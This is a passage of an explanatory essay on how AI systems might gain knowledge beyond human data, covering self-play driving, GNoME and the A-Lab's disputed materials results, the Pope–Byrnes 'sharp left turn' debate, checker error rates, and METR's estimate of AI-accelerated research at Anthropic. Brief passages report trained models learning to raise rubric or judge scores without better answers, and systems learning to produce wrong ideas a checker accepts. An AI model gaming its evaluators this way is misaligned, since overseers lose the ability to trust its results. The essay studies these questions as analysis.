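Recent work on self-driving cars shows how little human data may be needed. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars to reach a destination without crashing or leaving the road. They then had each program control one car while the surrounding traffic replayed recorded human journeys.

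| Training | Human driving data | Collisions the program caused |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | None | 2.1% |
| Self-play with a pull towards human driving | 30 minutes | 0.7% |
| Imitation, with further tuning | 52 days | 1.6% |

The cars learned most of what they needed from self-play and much of the rest from a small sample of human driving. With the sample, however, they left the road more often, in 1.4% of tests instead of 0.6%. The recorded traffic could not react to the program's car, so these figures may not hold on real roads.

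Developers can also supply conventions through the reward. The GIGAFLOW system learned to drive naturally without human driving data, but its designers had to tune nine parts of its reward. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports that programs from a later project built on GIGAFLOW's ideas crossed junctions without colliding but ignored stop signs and relied too much on other vehicles to cooperate.

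In Diplomacy and driving, the missing knowledge was how other people behave, which the rules of the task did not contain. A program can learn this quickly if someone has already recorded it, but otherwise it has to interact with people at their own pace. Cicero's 40 games with people took 72 hours, while Cornelisse and colleagues could simulate about 60 years of driving and train a program on it in 15 hours.

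## New materials: search guided by predictions that may be wrong

Self-play alone could not teach Diplomacy programs how people behave. Programs that search for new materials face a similar problem, because scientists can only approximately calculate how most real substances behave. The final test is a laboratory experiment, which takes hours or days and can also produce a wrong result.

Most of this work concerns inorganic crystals, the kind of solid used in batteries and microchips. A search has four steps: propose a crystal, predict whether it is stable, make it, and identify the product. Two projects published on the same day in November 2023 together covered all four. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes GNoME, a DeepMind system for the first two steps. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*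 (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, for the other two. The table combines figures from both papers.

| Step | Test | Speed | Measured failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose candidates | A neural network estimates the energy | Fast enough to filter over a billion | Under 20% of its final choices failed the next test |
| Predict stability | A quantum-mechanical calculation of the energy | Much slower | 16% of crystals with two or three elements failed a more accurate calculation |
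| Make the crystal | Robots mix and heat powders | Hours per batch | 70% of recipes did not produce the target |
| Identify the product | X-rays | 8 minutes per scan | 4 of 40 reported successes were inconclusive on re-analysis |

### GNoME: stable according to a calculation

A crystal is stable if its atoms cannot reach a lower energy by forming other substances. Suppose the pure elements A and B have zero energy, and their only known compound, AB, has an energy of −0.50 electronvolts (eV) per atom. The four atoms of A₃B could instead form two atoms of pure A and one unit of AB, with an average energy of −0.25 eV per atom. If the calculated energy of A₃B is −0.30 eV per atom, it counts as stable. But suppose someone then finds A₂B, with an energy of −0.44 eV per atom. The same four atoms could now form one atom of pure A and one unit of A₂B, averaging −0.33 eV per atom, so A₃B no longer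 counts as stable.

GNoME produced most of its candidates by swapping elements in known crystals. It could also replace only some of the atoms of an element, which led to more than half of its final discoveries. A second method started from a chemical formula alone and tried 100 random arrangements of the atoms. Neural networks estimated the energy of each candidate, and a standard quantum-mechanical method, density functional theory (DFT), calculated it for the promising ones. The results became training data for the next networks. Over six rounds, the share of promising candidates that were stable according to DFT rose from under 6% to over 80% for the first method, and from under 3% to 33% for the second.

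These percentages measure agreement with DFT, not with experiments. The networks learned from DFT's results, so they also learned its errors, and more rounds of training would not remove them.

GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with those in earlier databases. Many were not stable compared with others GNoME had found, which left 381,000 new stable crystals to add to the previous total of about 48,000. Merchant and colleagues found that experimenters had independently made 736 of GNoME's crystals. GNoME had worked from databases saved in 2021, so these matches are good evidence that some of its predictions were right. The matches are 0.2% of the 381,000, but this is not a success rate, because nobody had tried to make most of the others and databases don't list failed attempts. *From prediction to realization*, a review of the field, likewise contrasts the millions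 of structures that AI has predicted with the several hundred that people had made when it was published.

### Are the predictions new and useful?

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), who have both spent decades making new materials, found "scant evidence" of compounds among GNoME's predictions that were at once new, believable and useful. They welcomed GNoME's approach because many breakthroughs have come from exploring large collections of known compounds. Their main objection was that GNoME often put similar atoms in separate, regular positions when a real crystal would mix them at random.

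One example is TbSmSeO₂, in which terbium (Tb) and samarium (Sm) have the same charge and are nearly the same size. Random mixing becomes more favourable as the temperature rises. For equal numbers of two kinds of atom, it lowers the free energy, which determines what is stable at a given temperature, by

k × T × ln 2 per mixed atom

where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At 1,000 kelvin, this comes to about 0.060 eV per mixed atom, or 0.024 eV averaged over all five atoms in the formula. That is more than twice the GNoME networks' average error of 0.011 eV. The DFT calculations were for absolute zero, where the term vanishes, so they could favour an ordered arrangement that would not survive in a furnace. The mixed version would have the same structure as a compound that chemists reported in 1960, with different metals.

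This problem appears to be widespread. Separating similar atoms usually makes a crystal less symmetrical, and the two most common types of symmetry in the main database of experimental structures account for about 16% of its entries but only about 2% of GNoME's. Cheetham and Seshadri also picked ten GNoME entries at random and matched every one to a known structure. The sample is small, and even if a quarter of all entries had no known counterpart, ten random entries would all match about 6% of the time. An entry with a known structure can also contain a new combination of elements, though chemists may regard the change as trivial.

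Usefulness was a separate problem, since about 11% of the entries contain radioactive elements such as actinium, which is so scarce that a tonne of uranium yields less than a milligram. Cheetham and Seshadri argued that a compound becomes a material only when someone shows that it is useful, and by that standard GNoME had produced a list of proposed materials. They still found its chemical formulas credible overall and expected some to be striking new compounds. Merchant and colleagues had themselves listed disorder, and whether people could make the crystals, as open problems.

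### The A-Lab: robots, recipes and X-rays

The A-Lab tried to make 57 compounds that were stable or nearly stable according to calculations. For each target, language-processing models trained on 33,343 published procedures generated up to five recipes. Robots mixed the powders, heated them for four hours at the chosen temperature, ground up the product and scanned it with X-rays.

If the target made up no more than half of the product, a planning program looked for a better route. It kept a record of which pairs of substances had reacted and what they had formed. For example, the first recipes for CaFe₂P₂O₉ produced two intermediate compounds that would release only 0.008 eV per atom in forming the target, so the reaction stalled. The program found a route through a different intermediate that would release 0.077 eV per atom, and the yield rose by about 70%.

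Crystals scatter X-rays at particular angles, producing a pattern of peaks. The A-Lab had no measured patterns for its targets, so it simulated them from the predicted structures. A neural network suggested which compounds a sample contained, and a second program adjusted details such as the spacing of the atoms until the simulated pattern fitted the measured one as well as possible. Different structures can produce nearly identical patterns, so a good fit does not prove that the compounds were identified correctly.

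The experiments also exposed mistakes in the calculations. Every attempt to make one target, La₅Mn₅O₁₆, instead produced LaMnO₃, a well-known compound that DFT wrongly predicts to be highly unstable. Among the 57 targets, those predicted to be more stable were not clearly easier to make. Most failures came from slow reactions, and people later made two of the failed targets by regrinding the samples and heating them to higher temperatures.

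### What had the A-Lab made?

The team first published its results as *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, reporting 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that none of the 41 was new. They examined these and two more that had needed human help, and counted the problems among the 36 compounds that supposedly made up more than half of their samples. Only one of the 36 had no problems, and some had more than one.

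| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The simulated pattern fitted the measured one very poorly | 18 |
| The team had replaced the predicted structure with a different one to fit the data | 8 |
| Nothing showed that the atoms were ordered as predicted, and a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| The A-Lab identified the compound correctly, but it was already known | 3 |

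Mg₃NiO₄ shows how they reached these conclusions. In the predicted crystal, magnesium and nickel occupy separate positions, which would produce an extra X-ray peak at about 21 degrees. The measured pattern had no such peak. Chemists have long known that magnesium oxide and nickel oxide can mix in any proportion, and the width of the crystal's repeating unit changes steadily with the mix. It is 4.214 ångströms for pure magnesium oxide, 4.172 for pure nickel oxide and 4.203 for the A-Lab's sample. The share of nickel is therefore about

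(4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) = 26%

which is almost exactly the one part in four that the robots had put in. The sample was probably an ordinary mixture of the two oxides.

Five other compounds were close relatives of Naples Yellow, a lead and antimony pigment that the ancient Egyptians used. Chemists had described disordered versions of all five in the 1980s. For one of them, the predicted crystal differs from the known one only in how the tin and antimony atoms are arranged. Tin has 50 electrons and antimony has 51, so they scatter X-rays almost identically. Even if the robots had made the predicted crystal, the A-Lab could hardly have distinguished it from the known one with its X-ray scan.

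Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs and did not consider their fits definitive. But some of their evidence, such as the missing peak, does not depend on fine details.

*Nature* has since corrected the paper and removed "novel" from its title. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues replied that by "novel" they had meant new to the A-Lab's prediction system, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and re-analysed the other 40 reported successes by hand, confirming 36 and finding four inconclusive. Outside reviewers assessed the new analysis. The corrected success rate is 36 out of 57, or 63%.

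The two sides are partly answering different questions. Szymanski and colleagues count a disordered version of a target as a success, and now acknowledge earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many targets. On that basis, the A-Lab worked out how to make dozens of compounds for which its programs had no recipe. That is an achievement in automation, but it adds little or nothing to the list of known materials. The sides still disagree about what some samples contained, and X-ray patterns alone may not resolve this.

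### Automated laboratories in 2026

The Berkeley group's next system works inside a sealed, nitrogen-filled box, so it can handle materials that air would ruin. Fei, Rendy and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory for Air-Sensitive Lithium Halide Spinel*, used it to look for solids that conduct lithium ions and could replace the liquid in batteries. People designed the first 77 samples and 12 later ones, and AI agents based on GPT-5 designed the other 263. A sample counted as a success if it conducted well enough and was at least 80% spinel, the crystal structure they wanted.

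None of the initial human-designed samples succeeded. One of the agents' first 75 samples did, as did four of their last 75. Fei and colleagues call this a fourfold improvement, but if samples in both groups had been equally likely to succeed, at least four of the five successes would fall in the later group about 18% of the time.

Individual results show more clearly what the agents could do. The best conductor came from a composition much like one that had done poorly in the first tests. An agent noticed signs of an incomplete reaction and raised the temperature in steps from 450°C to 550°C, which tripled the conductivity. Another sample scored almost as well, but it always contained an impurity from a family of known good conductors. The agents never managed to remove the impurity without losing the conductivity, so it was probably responsible for the score. AlphaEvolve's faulty evaluators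 similarly rewarded something other than what the researchers wanted.

One finding has some support from outside the project. The agents noticed that extra iron improved an iron compound, tried the same change with manganese, and raised the conductivity about 30-fold. A similar manganese compound was already in the literature, and a systematic study of the same chemical family appeared after the experiments had ended. The agents had therefore rediscovered the family, possibly with help from papers in GPT-5's training data.

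The agents often explained their results by how the metal atoms were arranged in the crystal. The laboratory had no instrument that could test these explanations, so they remained guesses. The same question, whether the atoms were ordered or disordered, had caused trouble for the first A-Lab.

Other groups have used AI to choose experiments while keeping people closely involved. A Duke University team asked AI to recommend conditions for growing a semiconductor only a few atoms thick, based on published papers and the limits of the team's own equipment. The crystal grew on the first attempt, though students had expected months of trial and error, according to 孙 (2026), in *一个材料科学家，敢把实验室交给AI*. This is a single success, and it was a better way to make a familiar kind of material. The team also found that published recipes often depend on particular equipment and may fail in other laboratories.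 NC State's announcement *Self-Driving Chemistry Lab Discovers Catalysts That Can Switch Products on Demand* (2026) describes an automated search through hundreds of catalyst recipes and reaction conditions.

### How much experiments slow the search

GNoME could propose 381,000 crystals because it ran no experiments. The A-Lab tested 353 recipes in 17 days, while AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. At the A-Lab's original pace of 57 targets in 17 days, attempting all of GNoME's crystals would take about 310 years.

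In the newer laboratory, each heating cycle took 21 hours on average. Its two six-sample furnaces could process at most 14 samples a day, and the laboratory averaged fewer than seven. People also had to seal samples for the X-ray machine by hand. Sisson (2026) reports in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* that today's A-Lab works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, but a spill or a jammed rack can stop it until a student logs in to help.

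A hundred laboratories like the first A-Lab could try to make every material on GNoME's list in about three years, if they could get the ingredients. But at the A-Lab's rate of about six recipes per target, they would produce more than two million X-ray patterns. Experts spent over a year disagreeing about what a few dozen of the A-Lab's patterns showed.

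## Whether AI could quickly collect unrecorded knowledge in fields without a checker

Better measurements can eventually establish what a robotic laboratory has made, but many questions in law, business, politics and ethics have no comparable test. Since 2023, several writers have argued about how much AI could teach itself in such fields. Their exchange is part of a wider debate over the "sharp left turn", a hypothetical sudden jump in AI's abilities after which existing safety methods would stop working.

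### Is there a store of learning left to release?

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope estimates how much learning people lose when they die. Evolution adjusts a species' genes once per generation. Pope assumes a human brain makes two small updates a second for 20 years, or about 1.2 billion in all. Without culture, death would erase all of them. If culture preserves one part in 10,000, each generation passes on about 120,000 updates, so Pope concludes that culture accumulates knowledge roughly 100,000 times as fast as evolution.

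On this account, human abilities jumped because culture began to save learning that had previously been lost. Pope argues that AI development has no waste on that scale. Developers train each leading model from scratch, but each uses several times as much computing as the last. If each used ten times as much, all the earlier models together would have used 1/10 + 1/100 + … = 1/9 as much as the newest, so reusing all of that computing would add only about 11%.

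One reader of the essay suggested that language models now waste learning in a similar way, because they reason at length about a hard problem and then lose what they worked out. Another replied that developers can train a model on its reasoning, whereas evolution could never write an animal's experiences into its genes. Reinforcement learning already trains models on their own reasoning for problems with checkable answers. For other problems, developers would first have to decide which reasoning was worth keeping.

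Pope allows that AI might still improve very quickly in two ways. AI systems could do AI research, with each improvement helping to produce the next. They could also gather their own training data, for example by running and analysing biology experiments much faster than human scientists. Pope expects either process to produce a smaller jump than culture did, because neither would suddenly replace a process thousands of times slower. He also expects narrower gains, because an AI can refine its existing data only so far without new experiments, and would need data from an unfamiliar field to master it.

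The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz disputed this in a reply the same year. He argued that many fast copies of an AI that matched a human researcher could speed up research by orders of magnitude, and that even if automation came in stages, the whole change might take only a few years. He also doubted that the gains would stay narrow, since people became broadly capable by using each new ability to overcome the next obstacle. Neither writer measured how much AI could learn in these ways, so their exchange doesn't settle how large any jump would be.

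Pope's argument has a gap when applied to unrecorded knowledge. AlphaZero learned nine unfamiliar versions of chess from their rules alone, with no store of lost learning to recover, because the rules let it play and score as many games as it needed. AI could therefore make a large, sudden gain in knowledge without a store like the one Pope describes. Whether it could do so in a given field depends on how much is undiscovered there, how easily AI can check it and how fast AI can collect it.

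### How much is undiscovered

There is no way to count the ideas a field has missed, and agreement among its experts is a poor guide. Nearly all backgammon experts favoured slotting for 30 years before a program showed them a better play. Expert opinion in law or management could contain many similar errors, but they are hard to identify without a program that can play out the alternatives.

Some of the missing knowledge may need no new experiments. Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, writes that in neuroscience, his own field, the data needed to answer a question often already exist in published papers that nobody has analysed well. For example, one paper might show that a drug lowers the level of some substance in the blood, and another that the same substance worsens a disease. If nobody had read both, treating the disease with the drug would be a new idea. An AI that had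 read both could propose it at once, although someone would still have to test it. This partly answers Pope, whose limit applies only to data that nobody has collected.

Other questions may have no lasting answer. The best price for a product depends on what competitors charge, and they will respond to any change. As in Diplomacy, a strategy that works against today's players may fail once they know about it, so AI would have to keep relearning part of what it found.

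### Judgment that improves without a checker

Byrnes argues that progress requires generating ideas, selecting the better ones, and building on those with no fixed end point. He thinks Pope focused on how well people and AI systems produce and pass on ideas, and neglected how they select and build on them. The rules of chess provide perfect selection, as does Lean for formal mathematics, and a test suite can do the same for a particular programming problem. Moral philosophy, macroeconomics, military strategy, law and business have no comparable way to select ideas.

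People nevertheless built modern mathematics without proof assistants. Byrnes observes that a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics. They select ideas with what he calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with everything else they know. Discernment improves with practice, even if nobody supplies the right answers. An AI with the same ability could keep improving in any field.

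Byrnes considers the cynical reply that the fields without an outside test are the ones that have made little progress. On this view, generals abandon an old strategy only after disastrous defeats, and a company with a bad plan may not find out until it goes bankrupt. He thinks this is partly true but much too strong. However, mathematics is a favourable example for him because it had a slow checker long before it had a fast one. A trained reader can go through a written proof line by line, and a false theorem will eventually contradict a true one, whereas a mistaken theory of management can survive for decades without producing any contradiction. The history of mathematics therefore shows that judgment can achieve a lot with occasional correction, but it does not show how much it can achieve without any.

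In January 2025, Byrnes noted that AI had not autonomously proved any long-standing conjecture. That is no longer true after the proofs of 2026. His larger point was that people developed mathematics from scratch without proof assistants and AI could not. The new proofs do not test this, because the models that found them had learned from centuries of human mathematics, and Lean checked many of the most important results.

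Pope and Byrnes largely agree that a system can teach itself only if it is better at judging its answers than at producing good ones. Pope expects that in most fields the system's scores for its own answers will eventually drift away from their real quality, and further training will then stop helping. He argues that if people had a quick, reliable way to tell which of two scientific theories or military strategies was better, the world would already look very different. Byrnes puts more weight on the possibility that the system's judgment improves too.

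Experiments with rubrics and model judges mostly fit Pope's expectation, because the trained models learned to raise their scores without giving better answers. These results don't rule out a better judge, since skills that models learn on checkable problems might also improve their judgment in fields like law.

The two also disagree about experiments. Byrnes calls it nonsense to measure how far an AI has gone beyond human knowledge by counting the data sets it has gathered, because some scientists learn far more than others from the same number of measurements. Suppose one of 1,000 possible treatments works and a laboratory can test one a day. Testing them in random order would take about 500 days on average, while a scientist who correctly narrowed the list to ten would need five or six. Judgment can replace most of the experiments, but in this example the scientist still needs the last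 few to show that the treatment works.

### What a small error rate does to a large search

The accuracy of the judgment matters more when good ideas are rare. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of an AI's candidate ideas is right, and that its checker accepts every right idea and 1% of the wrong ones. A search through a million candidates would give these results:

| | Candidates | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
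| Right | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,990 |

Only 1,000 of the 10,990 accepted ideas are right, or about 9%. A search through a billion candidates would find a thousand times as many right ideas, but they would still be 9% of those accepted. In general, the share of accepted ideas that are right is

p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of candidates that are right, t is the share of right ones that the checker accepts, and f is the share of wrong ones that it accepts. The number of candidates does not appear in the formula. The next table keeps t at 100% and changes the other two.

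| Wrong ideas accepted | Share right if 1 candidate in 1,000 is right | Share right if 1 candidate in 100 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 9% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.01% | 91% | 99% |

Making candidates ten times more likely to be correct helps about as much as making the checker accept a tenth as many wrong ones. Lean accepts so small a share of wrong proofs that a search can produce almost any number of them without contaminating its results.

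A list of ideas that is only 9% right can still be useful if a slow, reliable test follows. In the example, the checker reduces a million experiments to 10,990 without losing any of the right ideas. At the A-Lab's original pace, that would cut the work from more than 800 years to about nine. Without a later test, people would have no way to pick out the right ideas from the 10,990 plausible ones.

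A second checker would help a great deal if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. If it also accepted 1% of wrong ideas, about 100 of the 9,990 wrong ideas would remain, and 91% of the final list would be right. But if it accepted half of the wrong ideas that the first one accepted, only 17% of the list would be right. Two language models trained on much the same human writing may well share that many mistakes.

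Errors do the most damage when new ideas build on earlier ones. Suppose a new theory depends on three ideas from a list in which only 9% are right. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is about 1 in 1,300. If 99% of the list is right, that chance rises to 97%. Mathematicians can build on a long chain of earlier theorems because each is almost certainly true.

The calculation also assumes that the checker's error rate stays the same. That becomes less likely when a system trains on the checker's verdicts, because the system learns to produce wrong ideas that the checker accepts. If the share of wrong ideas accepted rose from 1% to 5%, only 2% of the accepted ideas would be right. A longer search could then leave people worse off than a short one.

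### Learning from results in the world

In their 2025 essay "The Era of Experience", which Crouse reports is part of a forthcoming book, David Silver and Richard Sutton propose AI systems that learn continuously over long periods. The rewards would come from the measured consequences of an action rather than from a person's opinion of it beforehand. They believe current methods already provide a strong enough foundation for such systems.

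"Welcome to the Era of Experience" gives the example of AlphaProof, which, according to The Decoder, generated more than 100 million proof steps by itself. The paper also describes hypothetical health assistants that track people's sleep and adjust their advice, and tutors that follow a student for years. AlphaProof is little evidence of whether these would work, because the proof checker Lean can accept or reject a proof step almost immediately, and health advice and tutoring have no such checker.

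A sleep assistant would need a measure of success. If it relied on a tracker that mistakes lying still for sleeping, it would be rewarded for advising people to stay in bed, even though they might report feeling less rested. Silver and Sutton suggest that people could set a broad goal and the system could learn which measurements to use as rewards for that goal. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a blog post about their proposal, objects that they do not explain how the system would choose the measurements or which should take priority when two conflict.

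If the measurements were good enough, though, such a system might learn a great deal about sleep quickly. Suppose each change in advice takes two weeks to test and is worth finding if it adds 10 minutes of sleep a night. Suppose also that average nightly sleep varies between people with a standard deviation of 60 minutes. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need about 1,130 people, half of them following the old advice, to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A service with a million willing users could run about 885 trials at once, or 23,000 a year.

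Many of the apparent successes would be flukes. If 1 change in 100 helped, the trials would detect about 184 of the 230 useful ones, but about 570 useless ones would also look helpful by chance. Repeating the trials for all the apparent successes would take only another two weeks, and 91% of the changes that succeeded again would be useful. Repetition works here because a fluke in one trial does not make a fluke in the next more likely. It would not correct for a faulty sleep tracker, which would produce the same error every time.

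AI can therefore collect a field's unrecorded knowledge fairly quickly even without a fast automatic checker, if the field has a trustworthy measurement and many people or objects to measure. Running trials in parallel helps less when each idea depends on the result of the one before. In the sleep example, improvements that built on one another could advance by only 26 steps a year, while AlphaGo Zero could build on millions of its own games in three days. A tutor trying to improve students' careers might wait ten years for the result of a single step. The effects of a new constitution or a military alliance may take even longer to appear, and there are few cases to compare.

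### AI research as a test case

AI research is a useful test case because its results are partly checkable and because it is Pope's first exception. An AI system can try a new training method on a small model and measure the result with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. But benchmarks leave out many qualities that people want in a model, and a method that helps a small model may fail on a large one. Testing at full scale can occupy expensive computers for weeks.

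The time these tests take can limit the benefit of faster thinking. Suppose a researcher needs a week to plan an experiment that takes three weeks to run, and half of the experiments succeed. If an AI can plan the experiment in an hour, the cycle falls from 28 days to about 21, which allows only a third more experiments in the same time. If the AI's better judgment also raises the success rate to 75%, successes come twice as often as they did without the AI.

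In late 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the work, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Their main evidence was an index that combines the results of many benchmarks.

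| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in computing did not explain the change. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace would have reached about 1.2 without AI.

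Outsiders cannot fully check this conclusion. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help competitors. Much of it could also be interpreted in more than one way. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic also withheld the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

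By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant acceleration of the lab's AI research as a whole, although AI had automated some parts of it. According to the news site Decrypt, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google's index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate. In an interview published on 29 November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International.

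The two assessments could both be right, because they cover different companies and Anthropic may have got more help from its models. Measurement may also explain part of the gap. METR estimated 1.4 for all developers together, and one of its explanations was that Anthropic's earlier scores had understated what its models could do, which would make the later improvement look too large. Mowshowitz argues that public models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but that adding Anthropic's unreleased models makes a continuing acceleration more likely.

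Even a true doubling would be much smaller than the jump that Pope attributes to culture. The evidence so far fits his expectation that AI research would speed up AI progress less abruptly. It is a weaker guide to where the process will end, because an acceleration that feeds on itself can start small. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) warns that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Anthropic's policy includes a threshold that is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate and AI is a plausible cause. On 10 November, it announced that it had reached this threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what current ones had done.

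Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, argues that doubling progress takes much more than double the research work, because researchers find the easiest ideas first and all their experiments share a limited supply of computing. If progress grew with the square root of the work done, for example, doubling progress would take four times as much work. For the same reasons, collecting a field's unrecorded knowledge can remain slow even when its researchers suddenly become much more productive.

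METR's figures also do not show what kind of help AI provided. Progress speeds up both when a model runs known kinds of experiment faster and when it thinks of methods no person had considered, but the model itself supplies the new ideas only in the second case. The withheld evidence might show how much of each happened at Anthropic.

They also do not show an equal improvement in fields without a checker. The index consists of tasks with clear answers, so a method that improved a model's legal or political judgment might barely change the model's score. The research group Epoch AI found a similar acceleration across several measures of AI capability, apparently beginning with the reasoning models of 2024, but cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. Its measures came mostly from programming and mathematics. To extend them to law or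 strategy, researchers would have to find questions that later events settle, such as how a court will rule or whether a new product will sell, and then wait for the answers.
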